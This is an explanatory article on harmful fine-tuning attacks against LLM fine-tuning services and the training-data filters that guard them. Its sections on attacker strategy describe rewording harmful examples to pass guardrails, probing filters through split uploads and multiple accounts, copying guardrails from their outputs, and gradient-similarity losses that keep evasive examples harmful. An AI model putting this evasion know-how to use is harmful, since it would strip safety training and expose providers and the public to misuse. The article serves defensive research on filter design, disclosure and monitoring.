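# Training-data filters and attackers who adapt to them: why evasion weakens harmful examples, and what similarity losses restore

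## Fine-tuning services, their data filters and attackers who adapt

A fine-tuning service lets a customer adapt a company's language model by uploading examples, usually questions paired with the answers the customer wants. The company trains its model further on those examples and runs the new model on its own servers, where the customer can query it. Some uploads would teach a model to help with fraud or violence, so companies use a training-data filter to remove harmful examples or reject the upload before training. The filter is often a guardrail model, which is a language model used only to label text safe or unsafe. An attacker whose examples fail the check can reword them and try again. Examples reworded only to pass tend to be less effective at making the model harmful, and security researchers have proposed a similarity loss as a way for an attacker to preserve their effect.

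### Safety training and the service pipeline

A language model that has only been pre-trained, meaning trained to predict text from a very large corpus, rarely refuses anything. Before safety training, Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the questions in one safety benchmark, while Meta's safety-trained version gave almost none. Safety training mainly uses two methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate refusals to harmful questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the model for writing the kind of answers people prefer.

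*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), describes the service as a two-stage pipeline. The provider safety-trains its model once, then trains a copy on each customer's data. A filter screens that data before the second stage. Providers do not usually repeat the safety training afterwards because, according to the survey, doing so for every customer takes too much computation and can damage the skill the customer paid for. The customer's examples are therefore normally the last thing the model learns from. If they make the safety-trained model comply with harmful requests, this is called harmful fine-tuning.

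OpenAI, whose fine-tuning service was attacked in several of the early experiments, is closing that service in stages, according to its deprecations page. Organisations that had never run fine-tuning have been unable to start since 7 May 2026. Those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days have been unable to create new jobs since 2 July. The remaining active customers lose that ability on 6 January 2027. A customer's post on the company's forum, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quotes an email in which OpenAI calls this "winding down the fine-tuning API and platform". Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. That date is 14 January 2027 for the main GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models.

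In late 2026, OpenAI still trains on uploads, but only from customers who have used the service recently, so an attacker with a new account cannot fine-tune a model there. This timetable applies only to OpenAI, but Huang and colleagues also name Google as a provider that screens customers' training data. Any company that trains a safety-trained model on strangers' data faces the same risk.

### Why a few examples are enough

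The first experiments showed that undoing safety training was very cheap. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20. The model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction, including ones not among the ten. None of the attacks with openly harmful examples needed more than a hundred of them, whereas safety training had used thousands or millions of data points.

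A provider who tests only whether the model has learned the customer's task can also miss the damage. According to *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), the model keeps its general command of language and its performance on harmless tasks but loses its refusals. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment on Llama-2-7B. They taught the raw model to refuse, then trained it on a sentiment-classification task, mixing in a growing share of harmful examples. Harmful answers rose with that share, while accuracy on the classification task barely changed.

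*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives the most developed explanation of why so little data can have such a large effect. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. The safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers forced the raw Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, to begin its replies with a stock refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Ordinary text already contains the pattern that a refusal, once begun, continues as a refusal. Safety training can therefore succeed by changing very little beyond the opening words, and when the researchers compared raw and safety-trained models token by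 token, most of the difference was in the first few positions.

The usual methods of safety training give the model little reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People who write model answers for supervised fine-tuning do not write replies that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. Under reinforcement learning, the model soon opens every reply to a harmful question with a refusal, so it almost never produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover. Its behavior after the opening stays close to that of the raw model. When the researchers supplied the first part of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied part grew longer.

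Harmful examples act on the same few tokens at the start of the answer. The loss on an example measures how badly the model predicts that example's answer. A safety-trained model predicts the opening of a harmful answer very badly because it predicts a refusal instead, and training corrects the largest errors most strongly. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, the share of test questions it answered harmfully rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

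This accounts well for the speed of the collapse, but less well for the spread of harm to questions the attacker never supplied. Huang and colleagues found that, as training on harmful examples went on, the model's loss also fell on other harmful answers it had not seen in that training. In a separate comparison, its loss on the original safety data rose with the share of harmful examples. They interpret this as two simultaneous processes, in which the model forgets its refusals and recovers harmful knowledge left from pre-training. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) draws on earlier work to suggest that a model may still represent a request as harmful internally while it complies. On that view, the training has cut the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it.

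Most of these figures come from 2023 models, and the confirmations listed in *Learning to Stay Safe* date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact numbers should not be applied to current systems. The shallowness can also vary with how the safety training is done. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting the safety data in stages made the model suppress unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of a reply about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. The paper connects this with better resistance to attacks that supply the reply's opening words, which is a different test from further training on harmful examples.

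### What each side controls, and how researchers keep score

Most of this research assumes that the customer controls only the uploaded data, though in 2023 OpenAI's service also let customers choose the number of passes over the data. The provider controls the training method, its settings and the deployment, and may delete or alter any example. Papers on defences usually also assume that the provider has one set of harmful questions with safe answers and another with harmful answers. The second set has to differ from the attacker's examples, since otherwise a test wouldn't show whether the defence works against new attacks.

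In their survey, Huang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of customer who upload harmful data. Some do it unknowingly, because the data came from real use and nobody inspected it. The researchers consider this the more common case, though they give no count. Others do it deliberately, for example to draw harmful answers from the provider's own servers and so expose the provider to legal trouble. An attacker may also just want the answers. For filter design, motive matters less than persistence, because a deliberate attacker learns from each rejection, while a careless customer uploads once and isn't trying to evade the filter.

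Fine-tuning services added filters after the first attacks. Outsiders know little about these filters. Huang and colleagues write in one place that OpenAI and Google adopted guardrail models, but in another only that OpenAI "seems to be adopting a moderation model". They tested one such model, released with BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful questions with safe and unsafe answers. It let through 7.71% of the harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of the harmless ones.

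The first figure, the leakage ratio, is the share of harmful examples that pass the filter. At 7.71%, an upload of a thousand harmful examples would leave about 77 in the training set if the provider deleted only what the filter flagged, and the 2023 experiments needed only ten. The comparison is loose, because those ten were chosen for their effect and used alone. But nobody had reworded the examples in this test to get past the filter, so 7.71% is closer to a lower limit on that filter's leakage than to a forecast. The second figure reflects the burden on honest customers, which limits how strict a provider can be.

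The harmful score is the percentage of harmful test questions that a model answers harmfully after training. Researchers use several names for it, including "attack success rate", and judge the answers in different ways. Some use a moderation model to flag harmful answers, while others only search for stock phrases. In 2023, Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5, and reported both the average rating and the share of answers that received a 5. The starting models also differ. Some papers use a model that its maker had already safety-trained, while Huang's group does the safety training itself. Because of these differences, a score of 60% in one paper and 70% in another may not reflect any difference between the attacks, so it is safer to compare conditions within one experiment.

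Neither number can replace the other, because a filter with a low leakage ratio can still pass a few potent examples, while the examples that get past a filter with a high ratio may teach the model nothing.

### Three ways of constructing toxic data

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) draw on more than 900 papers in *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety*, which covers language models from data collection to commercial use. They briefly discuss what they call toxic data construction, the preparation of training examples that get past a provider's filter, and sort the methods into three groups.

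Fixed-prompt strategies choose one disguise in advance and use it throughout. The survey's examples include instructions that describe the model as obedient, answers that only appear to refuse, and harmful content hidden by a cipher or inside innocent-looking text. Such a disguise stops working once the provider learns to recognise it.

In iterative-prompt strategies, attackers repeatedly revise their examples based on the filter's responses. According to the survey, "iterative optimization often weakens attack strength". If that holds generally, a filter is useful even when an attacker eventually evades it, because the examples that get through are weaker than the ones the attacker started with.

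Transfer learning strategies prepare examples on an open model and then use them, unchanged, on a closed model that the attacker cannot inspect or can query only a limited number of times. The survey's example fits its own definition poorly, because the model harmed is LLaMA, which is open. There is also some evidence that transfer between filters is hard. Huang and colleagues note that examples that one attack optimised against IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 did not transfer well to Meta's Llama Guard.

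The three groups overlap. An attacker can repeatedly revise examples against a private copy of a guardrail model and then try them on a provider whose filter is unknown, combining iteration with transfer. The groups are convenient for sorting papers, but they don't represent separate attackers.

The survey's claim that evading filters often weakens harmful examples is worded more confidently than its evidence supports. The claim takes up half a sentence and has no reference, and the paragraph around it cites only two works. One is Virus, an attack published by Huang's group in 2025, which the survey credits with countering the weakening through a similarity loss. The other, by Qiang and colleagues in 2024, concerns backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave only when they appear. The survey mentions it for evading detection while keeping the content valid. Only the Virus paper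 directly addresses the weakening, and it comes from a group that was proposing a remedy for the problem. Even if the weakening it measured is real, one paper is little support for the word "often".

### Two meanings of "toxic"

The survey also uses "toxic" in two senses. Where it discusses cleaning pre-training data, the word describes text that a reader or classifier would flag on sight, such as abuse, pornography or violence. In the passage on iterative strategies, a similarity loss serves "to maintain toxicity" in examples that a filter has just accepted as safe. Since the filter was meant to catch objectionable wording, toxicity here has to mean how far training on an example moves the model towards harmful behaviour, whatever its text looks like.

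Examples that look harmful often make a model less safe when it is trained on them, as with a plainly criminal question and a helpful answer. But an example can also have either property without the other. In 2023 Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples with no explicitly toxic content that taught the model to put obedience first. After training on them, both Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo fulfilled almost any harmful instruction. Even ordinary instruction datasets weakened the safety of both models, though to a lesser extent. Conversely, in their 2024 work on shallow safety training, Qi and colleagues made a model safer by training it on replies that begin harmfully and then change into refusals, even though a guardrail model might well flag the first half of such a reply.

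A guardrail model that reads examples one at a time judges their text, while the harmful score depends only on how training on them changes the model. An attacker who repeatedly rewords examples using only the filter's verdicts learns whether the wording passes, but not what effect it will have in training. Rewording that removes what the filter flags can also remove what the model would have learned from, and the attacker finds this out only after the provider has trained the model. A similarity loss is meant to address this by penalising a reworded example when it would change the model's weights differently from the original.

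## Deciding what a rejected upload should reveal

An attacker who revises examples until they pass a training-data filter relies on filter feedback, which is whatever the provider tells the uploader about the check. Some providers keep this to a minimum. But filters also reject harmless data by mistake, and an honest customer then needs the same information to fix the file.

### Five kinds of feedback

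An uploader who receives a bare rejection learns only that the file failed. The provider can add the category of harm, such as violence, or list the lines that the filter flagged. It can also return a numerical harmfulness score for each example. An uploader with full access to the filter's weights learns the most and can test any number of revisions in private. Anyone has that access if the provider uses a guardrail model that is free to download.

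The table compares, in bits, roughly the most that a single check of a 1,000-example file could reveal, assuming four categories of harm. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

| Feedback | What the uploader learns | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rejection | Whether the whole file passed | 1 bit |
| Harm category | Which of the four kinds of harm the filter found | 4 bits |
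| Flagged lines | Which of the 1,000 examples failed | 1,000 bits |
| Numerical scores | How close each example came to passing | More than 1,000 bits, depending on precision |
| Filter's weights | The verdict and score for any text, without uploading it | No limit |

Real replies reveal less than this, because the uploader can often guess part of the answer beforehand. The order also assumes large files. If a file holds a single example, rejecting it without explanation reveals as much as flagging the line.

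Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, studied how the information in a system's responses shortens an attack. They treat an attack as a series of queries meant to discover something hidden, such as whether a certain wording will succeed. If each response reveals I bits about the hidden fact, and the attacker accepts a probability ε of being wrong, their formula gives the number of queries needed as log₂(1/ε)/I. With ε at 1%, an attacker who learns 0.01 bits per query needs about 660 queries, and one who learns 0.1 bits needs about 66.

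The formula can't be the strict minimum that Kaneko and Baldwin say it is. If a response settled a yes-or-no question outright, it would carry one bit and a single query would be enough, but the formula gives seven. Their experiments better support the general rule that doubling the information in each response halves the number of queries. They attacked seven language models to extract hidden instructions, obtain harmful answers and recover text they had made the models forget. When an attack adapted to each response, the number of queries fell in almost exact inverse proportion to the estimated information. Attackers who saw only a model's answers needed about a thousand queries. Seeing the numerical scores behind each word as well cut this to about a hundred, and seeing the model's full reasoning cut it to a few dozen. Attacks that never adapted gained nothing from the scores.

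The experiments used chat models, so the counts do not apply to upload filters. But numerical scores reduced those counts tenfold, which is a good reason for a provider to be wary of returning such scores.

### What experiments assume and what services return

The main experiments on the similarity loss come from the end of this range where the attacker can learn the most. Huang's group tested its attack, *Virus* (2025), entirely on open models in its own environment, including the guardrail model that served as the filter, so it could access the filter's weights. Customers of commercial services have much less information.

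Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the checks on fine-tuning GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 through its Azure cloud service. Before training, Microsoft screens the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds anything above a set severity, the job fails and the customer receives a message that lists the categories and tells them to fix the data and try again. Customers can't change the thresholds. Microsoft also tests the finished model before deployment, and again names the categories if the model fails.

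Some Azure customers have quoted messages with more detail than Microsoft's published sample. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, quotes one that reads "violence (70)" and ends with a heading for line numbers but lists none. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, also received a category and an empty list, and asked how anyone could repair a dataset without knowing which rows were at fault. Azure can list lines in other cases. Nas (2025), in *GPT-4o Finetuning Failed*, quotes a message about formatting errors that gives the numbers of all 22 affected lines. It is unclear whether Microsoft leaves out the harmful lines on purpose. If the 70 in Ayala's message is the number of flagged examples, an uploader can watch that number fall between attempts even while the file as a whole keeps failing.

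OpenAI's customers describe something closer to a bare rejection. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on the company's forum, a customer quotes a message headed "unsafe training file". It gives two possible reasons: the file contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's policies, or it attempts to create model outputs that do. The message didn't identify the category of violation or the line that triggered it. The customer had already run the data through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged nothing.

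That tool gives far more detailed feedback than the fine-tuning check. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), it is free and returns an overall verdict, plus a verdict and a score for each category. But customers report that its results do not predict what happens to a training file. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* and *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files*, customers describe jobs that failed even though the public tool had flagged none of the examples they submitted. A customer in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* removed 17 flagged examples out of 900 and still could not get the rest accepted. Another customer in that thread reported that examples the public tool had blocked went through fine-tuning. OpenAI may be using a different model or threshold for training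 files. Either way, the public scores seem to be a poor guide to the private filter, for attackers as well as honest customers.

Verdicts can also appear inconsistent. The customer who started *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs* ran two jobs at once on data that differed only in the label on the instructions. One job finished and OpenAI blocked the other. Such inconsistency makes each reply less informative, but it also gives a persistent attacker a reason to resubmit a rejected file almost unchanged.

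Forum posts are evidence of what customers experienced, but they can't show how often OpenAI's filter makes mistakes. Outsiders can't check whether the rejected files were as clean as their owners believed, and customers whose jobs succeed have little reason to post.

### What an explanation gives away

OpenAI appears to have chosen vague messages deliberately, at least for images. A customer called wguo6358 opened the thread *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation* about rejected photographs of industrial sites. A poster who spoke for the company wrote there that it had kept its error messages "intentionally vague at first to prevent abuse". One message put a policy violation, an unreachable file and an oversized file on the same line, and the customer spent time on the wrong cause. The poster promised that future messages would give reasons but said OpenAI could not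 identify each skipped example, except where a violation was serious enough to block the whole file. The poster did look up this customer's job, though, and listed twelve images to inspect. Some of them accidentally contained human faces, which OpenAI did not allow.

A list of flagged lines is probably what most honest customers need. Someone with 900 harmless examples wants to know which ones to look at. Knowing that an example scored 0.6 rather than 0.7 adds little, since the customer isn't trying to move the text gradually towards the threshold. An adapting attacker is trying to do that, and a score helps much more than a verdict, because after a bare rejection the attacker can't tell whether a failed revision was an improvement.

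Showing which lines were flagged carries its own risk, because it lets an attacker revise only those lines and leave the accepted examples alone. Revising an example tends to weaken it, so the accepted ones would keep their full training effect. After a rejection that gives no details, the attacker may reword or discard examples that had already passed.

Withholding the lines does not keep them secret for long, however. The customer who wrote *Fine tuning is almost impossible* was testing entries in separate uploads to find out which ones OpenAI would reject. In the longer thread on blocked files, other customers describe splitting up their data for the same reason. An attacker can slowly recover the missing information in the same way. Vague messages slow an attack, but they also make honest customers behave like attackers, which makes it harder for a provider to spot attackers by their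 pattern of uploads.

Naming the harm category to everyone seems a reasonable default, because it tells honest customers roughly what to look for and reveals at most a few bits per file. Providers could share flagged lines only after a member of staff has reviewed the job, as happened with the industrial photographs. This takes staff time, and customers in the thread on blocked files already complain of generic advice and weeks without a reply. Providers should keep numerical scores internal. Keeping the filter's weights private also helps, though Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* that an attacker can use a guardrail's answers to train a close copy of it for less than $85.

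### Watching the sequence of uploads

A provider can also limit how many replies an uploader collects. Kaneko and Baldwin suggest tying this limit to disclosure, so that a provider that doubles the information in each reply halves the number of attempts it allows. The limit needs to count examples as well as files, because a reply that flags individual lines in a file of 1,000 examples gives the uploader 1,000 separate test results. Charging for each attempt could also limit them, but Microsoft does not charge for jobs that fail its data check. This is fair to customers whose files are wrongly rejected, but it also makes an attacker's failed attempts free.

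Limits treat every resubmission alike, while stateful detection tries to pick out suspicious ones by comparing each new query with a record of earlier ones. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced the approach to counter query-based attacks on classifiers, where an attacker submits many slightly altered versions of an input and watches how the output changes. The detector finds the recorded queries most similar to the new one and calculates their average distance from it. If that distance is too small, the provider can block the account. The researchers set the threshold so that only 0.1% of queries would raise an alarm if someone submitted the classifier's whole training set in random order.

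That false alarm rate would not hold for fine-tuning, because customers' uploads are not like a random stream of unrelated images. A customer who fixes three lines and uploads the file again has submitted a near-duplicate. An attacker's thoroughly reworded example may share few words with the original, so a text detector would have to compare meanings. This would catch more attackers, but it would also flag more honest customers who reworded a sentence because the provider told them to fix it.

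Rejecting an upload gives the attacker feedback about the detector. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), a stateful defence called Blacklight cut the success of the best attacks of its time to as low as 0%. But *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reported that adaptive attacks raised success from near 0% against the best defence to almost 100% against each of four defences, including Blacklight. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) explains that these attacks adapted by using Blacklight's own rejections. A provider that immediately blocks a near-duplicate therefore shows the attacker where the threshold lies. Quietly referring the account to a member of staff would reveal less.

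Later defences consider more than the distance between two queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that comparing queries in pairs raises false alarms, because harmless queries sometimes resemble each other, and misses attackers who keep each step just outside the threshold. It instead analyses the whole query history. *MalProtect* (2023) tested another stateful defence on software that detects malware. On a dataset of Android apps, attackers evaded earlier stateful defences more than 60% of the time in most cases, but evaded MalProtect at most about 18% of the time.

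*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) also uses the order of the classifier's scores. These scores change in a characteristic way during an attack, so a detector that checks for this pattern can watch for looser similarities without raising too many alarms. The paper reports a false positive rate of 0.06, against 0.42 for other leading detectors. A fine-tuning provider could similarly use its filter's private scores to look for related examples that drift from harmful to safe over several uploads. However, honest customers who correct flagged data would produce the same drift. Even at a rate of 0.06, a provider with a thousand honest customers would wrongly suspect about sixty of them. That is too many to ban, though the provider could perhaps review them.

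All these experiments tested queries to classifiers, so their figures are weak evidence of how well monitoring would work on training files. Fine-tuning favours the defender in some ways, since uploads are slow and come from registered accounts. But a record of uploads is less useful when the provider doesn't know who sent them. *The Adaptive Arms Race* points out that some stateful defences rely on tying each query to one person through an account or internet address, and that attackers seldom cooperate with this. An attacker with several accounts could spread the attempts so that no single history looked suspicious. A provider could respond by comparing uploads across accounts, or by linking accounts through payment details and other records. Restricting who can start also helps. OpenAI no longer accepts organisations that are new to fine-tuning, so an attacker can't get more attempts there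 by registering another one.

Monitoring fails if an attacker has the filter's weights, or a good enough copy, and can test files in private and upload only the version that passes. The provider's record then contains one ordinary-looking file. Evasions do not always transfer between guardrail models, so a provider gains some protection by using a filter that is not publicly available.

### Retraining the filter on new evasions

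Once a provider discovers how harmful examples got past its filter, it can add them to the filter's training data. To test the retrained filter, the provider should leave whole kinds of evasion out of training and measure how many of those examples get through, because the next attacker will probably try something the filter has not seen. Holding back only some of the newly found examples would make the test too easy. If they all use the same disguise, the filter may have learned to recognise only that disguise.

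*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) tested an attack on Shieldstral, a small open guardrail model. The attack adds text to a harmful request so that the model judges something other than the request. Before retraining, it worked on 75% of the requests that the model would otherwise have flagged. After retraining, it worked on between 0.8% and 1.6%, even though the test used attack families absent from training. Retraining did little visible damage to ordinary accuracy. The chance that the model ranks a random harmful text above a random harmless one fell by at most 0.01, though Kanwat's formal test could not rule out a meaningful loss.

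Kanwat then let an automated search use the retrained model's scores, and the search got past the model on 47 of 50 items (94%). The held-out families had all shared one structural feature with the training families, and the search usually succeeded by dropping that feature. On 26 of the 47 items, the search also succeeded with harmless added text that didn't attempt the original trick, so part of the weakness was unrelated to the evasion that the retraining was meant to fix. The earlier attacks used no scores, so the gap between 1.6% and 94% reflects both an unfamiliar kind of attack and the value of a score to the attacker. This is one researcher's work on one small model, and the requests were not training examples, but it shows how a held-out test can mislead when its categories are drawn too narrowly.

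A filter retrained to catch a new evasion can forget an old one. Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ContiGuard*, address this problem in detectors of abusive online comments, where users keep inventing new ways to disguise words. Their system is updated for one kind of disguise after another. At each update, it keeps a sample of earlier texts and trains the new detector to represent them much as the old one did, to preserve the features used to recognise them. It also uses a language model to give the detector the probable meaning of each disguised text. Kang and colleagues report better results than both fixed detectors and other methods of continual updating. Disguised spellings are a simpler problem than harmful training examples in fluent prose, but a provider faces the same risk of forgetting. Each retrained filter needs testing on the evasions that earlier versions had learned to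 catch. It also needs testing on harmless customer data, because a filter trained on many disguises may start to detect them in innocent files.

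## Measuring what passes the filter and what harm it still does

A provider that has retrained its filter usually tests it by counting the harmful examples that still get through. The resulting leakage ratio can be a poor measure of the damage. In *Virus*, Huang's group describes a preliminary attack that got every harmful example past the filter but did no more damage than an unaltered upload from which the filter removed most of the harmful examples.

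### An experiment with the filter on and off

The researchers built a small imitation of a fine-tuning service. They first trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful questions. Each upload contained 500 examples. In the harmful uploads, 50 were harmful questions with harmful answers from the BeaverTails dataset, and 450 were school maths problems with worked solutions. Llama Guard 2, one of Meta's guardrail models, screened each upload, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the examples that passed. To get the harmful score, they put 1,000 harmful test questions to the fine-tuned model and used the BeaverTails guardrail model to judge its answers.

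The harmful examples in the uploads took one of three forms: plain harmful text, harmful text joined to a harmless maths problem, or joined text that an automated search had edited until the filter accepted it. The table includes runs without the filter for comparison.

| Harmful examples in the upload | Filter | Harmful examples that reached training | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | On | 0 | 4.1 |
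| Plain | Off | 50 | 55.8 |
| Plain | On | About 19 (38%) | 17.6 |
| Joined to harmless text | Off | 50 | 35.3 |
| Joined to harmless text | On | About 22 (44%) | 14.4 |
| Joined, then altered only to pass | On | 50 (100%) | 14.1 |

The filter removed about 31 of the 50 plain harmful examples, and the harmful score fell from 55.8 to 17.6. Harmless data alone gave a score of 4.1, so the harmful examples added 51.7 points without the filter and 13.5 with it.

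Joining the harmful text to a maths problem got about three more examples past the filter, but the harmful score fell because joining weakens the examples. Without a filter, the same number of harmful examples produced a score of 35.3 when joined and 55.8 when plain, a difference of about 20 points. One possible reason is that harmful examples work largely by changing the opening words of a reply, and a joined example opens with harmless text. The researchers did not test this explanation.

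All 50 altered examples reached training, and the harmful score was 14.1. The roughly 19 plain examples that passed the filter had produced 17.6. Above the baseline of 4.1, each altered example added 0.2 points on average, and each plain example that passed added about 0.7. The altered examples had the highest leakage ratio of the three attacks but the lowest harmful score.

The altered examples differ from the plain ones in two ways, because they were both joined and edited. Comparing them with joined but unedited examples, run with the filter off, isolates the effect of editing, since all 50 examples reached the model in both runs. The harmful score was 35.3 with the unedited examples and 14.1 with the edited ones. Relative to the baseline, editing reduced the increase in score from 31.2 points to 10.0, removing about two thirds of the training effect.

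Some of the other differences are too small to rely on. *Virus* gives one score per condition in its main results, with no spread across repeated runs. When only 1% of the upload was harmful, the score was 3.2, below the 4.1 for entirely harmless data, though the harmful examples are unlikely to have made the model safer. The even smaller gap between 14.1 and 14.4 is therefore not evidence of a real difference. With 1,000 test questions, the difference between two scores of this size has a typical chance error of about 1.6 points. The gap between 14.1 and 17.6 is about twice that, but this doesn't account for variation between training runs. It is safer to conclude only that 50 altered examples did no more harm than 19 plain ones, and not that they did less. The drop from 35.3 to 14.1 is more than ten times the chance error.

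A leakage ratio counts every example that passes as equally harmful, which may be wrong even when nobody has altered the examples. The researchers also varied the harmful share of the upload from 5% to 20% with the filter on. The average leakage ratio in these tests was about 35%, so each plain example that passed added roughly 0.6 or 0.7 points. Without the filter, each of the 50 plain examples added slightly more than one point. Perhaps harm grows faster than the number of examples, or perhaps Llama Guard 2 catches the most harmful examples and lets milder ones through. In the second case, the filter is better than its leakage ratio suggests. Training the model on 19 randomly chosen plain examples without the filter would help to tell these explanations apart.

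### Why altering an example to pass can weaken it

The search that edited the joined examples judged edits only by whether the filter would label the text safe. It therefore did not favor edits that exploited a blind spot in the filter over edits that damaged the harmful answer. If the filter works well, the words it reacts to will often be the same words that train the model to comply, and removing them is enough to get the text past the filter.

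Huang's group gives a more specific explanation, which it calls the gradient mismatch hypothesis. An example's gradient is the list of rates at which the loss on that example changes with each of the model's weights. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so two examples with the same gradient would change the model in the same way. Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between two gradients and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The similarity between the altered examples and the joined originals was 0.826, or an angle of about 34 degrees. The researchers conjecture that training on the altered examples pushed the model in a different direction, away from the harmful behaviour the originals would have taught.

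A similarity of 0.826 seems high for examples that had lost two thirds of their effect. Part of the match may come from the harmless maths problem, which was the same in both versions and would contribute a similar gradient however the harmful text changed. The figure also describes only the start of training, and the similarity fell further as training continued.

The researchers also tracked the model's loss on the original joined examples while it trained on the altered ones. This loss never dropped far and rose late in training, so the model was evidently not learning the original harmful answers. When the researchers optimised for gradient similarity alone, the loss dropped towards zero, as it would if training on the altered examples had the same effect as training on the originals.

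This fits the hypothesis but doesn't isolate the cause. The editing changed the wording, the gradient and the training effect at once, so the mismatch could just as easily be a side effect of the damaged text as a separate mechanism.

The altered examples may also have made the model worse at maths. It solved 27.1% of the maths test problems after training on them, compared with 30.0% after training on the joined examples that passed the filter and 32.0% after training on harmless data alone. The researchers suggest that the edits changed the model in a way that hurt its general ability, but the gap between 27.1% and 30.0% could easily be chance.

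### A similar problem in rewriting abusive comments

Text detoxification researchers have met the same difficulty with the opposite aim. Detoxification means rewriting an abusive comment in neutral language while keeping its meaning. Some systems rewrite the comment, score it with a detector, and rewrite it again if it still looks toxic. Any polite sentence would pass the detector, even one unrelated to the original, so researchers check separately whether the meaning has survived.

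*Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) describes how annotators produced the competition's reference data. They rewrote comments to remove the abuse, then judged separately whether the meaning was the same and whether the new version was still offensive. The organisers told them to delete words only as a last resort. The annotators could not rewrite some comments because nothing would have been left without the abuse. For the French data, the organisers had a language model judge which comments could be rewritten without drastically changing the content. It rejected about half of the most toxic comments but only 22% of the moderately toxic ones.

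In an exploratory study, *AEGIS*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) used small language models to rewrite abusive comments and had a larger model rate the results from 1 to 5. Unguided rewriting scored 4.37 for removing toxicity but only 1.87 for preserving meaning. When the system told the rewriting model which words were harmful, the scores were 4.00 and 3.00. Adding a step in which the model criticised and revised its own output, with instructions to consider both toxicity and meaning, raised them to 4.66 and 3.19. More rounds of revision did not always help, because removing more toxicity could also remove meaning. An older system in the same comparison scored 5.00 for meaning but only 1.53 for removing toxicity, as one would expect if it had hardly changed the text.

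Multiplying measures together is one way to keep a system from getting a high overall score by doing well on only one of them. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry in Dementieva's competition that sent a comment back for another rewrite if a classifier still labeled it toxic. The system scored 0.922 out of 1 for non-toxicity but 0.612 on the competition's official score, which multiplied non-toxicity, similarity of meaning and fluency for each comment and then averaged the results. A fluent, inoffensive sentence that had lost the original meaning would score close to zero under this method, but could still do quite well under an ordinary average of the three measures.

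Harmful training examples are in one respect harder to disguise than abusive comments. A commenter can often make the same point without the insult, but in a helpful answer to a criminal question, the content itself is the harm. A competent filter should still reject a faithful paraphrase of that answer. If an edited version passes, either the filter misjudged it or the edit changed what the answer conveys.

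Detoxification is only a partial comparison, because it tries to preserve meaning for a human reader, while an attacker only needs to preserve the effect on the model. Altered text can be unreadable to a person and still have much the same gradient, or it can keep its general sense and lose whatever taught the model to comply. An evaluator can learn something about the edits by reading the altered examples or scoring them for similarity of meaning, but measuring their training effect requires training a model on them with the filter off or, if they all pass, with it on.

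### How far the weakening extends

The central result, the drop from 35.3 to 14.1, comes from one model, one filter, one set of harmful data and one kind of search. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with two other customer tasks, classifying the sentiment of film reviews and sorting news articles by topic. On these tasks, plain examples gave harmful scores of 13.4 and 13.9 after filtering, and joined examples gave 9.3 and 6.6. Joining text therefore did not help the attacker on any of the three tasks. But for examples altered only to pass the filter, the main results cover just the maths task, so there is much less evidence that alteration itself weakens examples.

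The explanation gives some reason to expect a similar weakening elsewhere, since any search that rewards only passing the filter does nothing to preserve the training effect. It doesn't predict how large the weakening will be. A filter with obvious gaps may accept a text after edits that barely change the harmful answer and so weaken it only slightly, while a stricter filter might force the search to destroy most of the answer. The two-thirds figure was measured on Llama Guard 2 with this particular search, so a provider with a different filter would need to measure its own.

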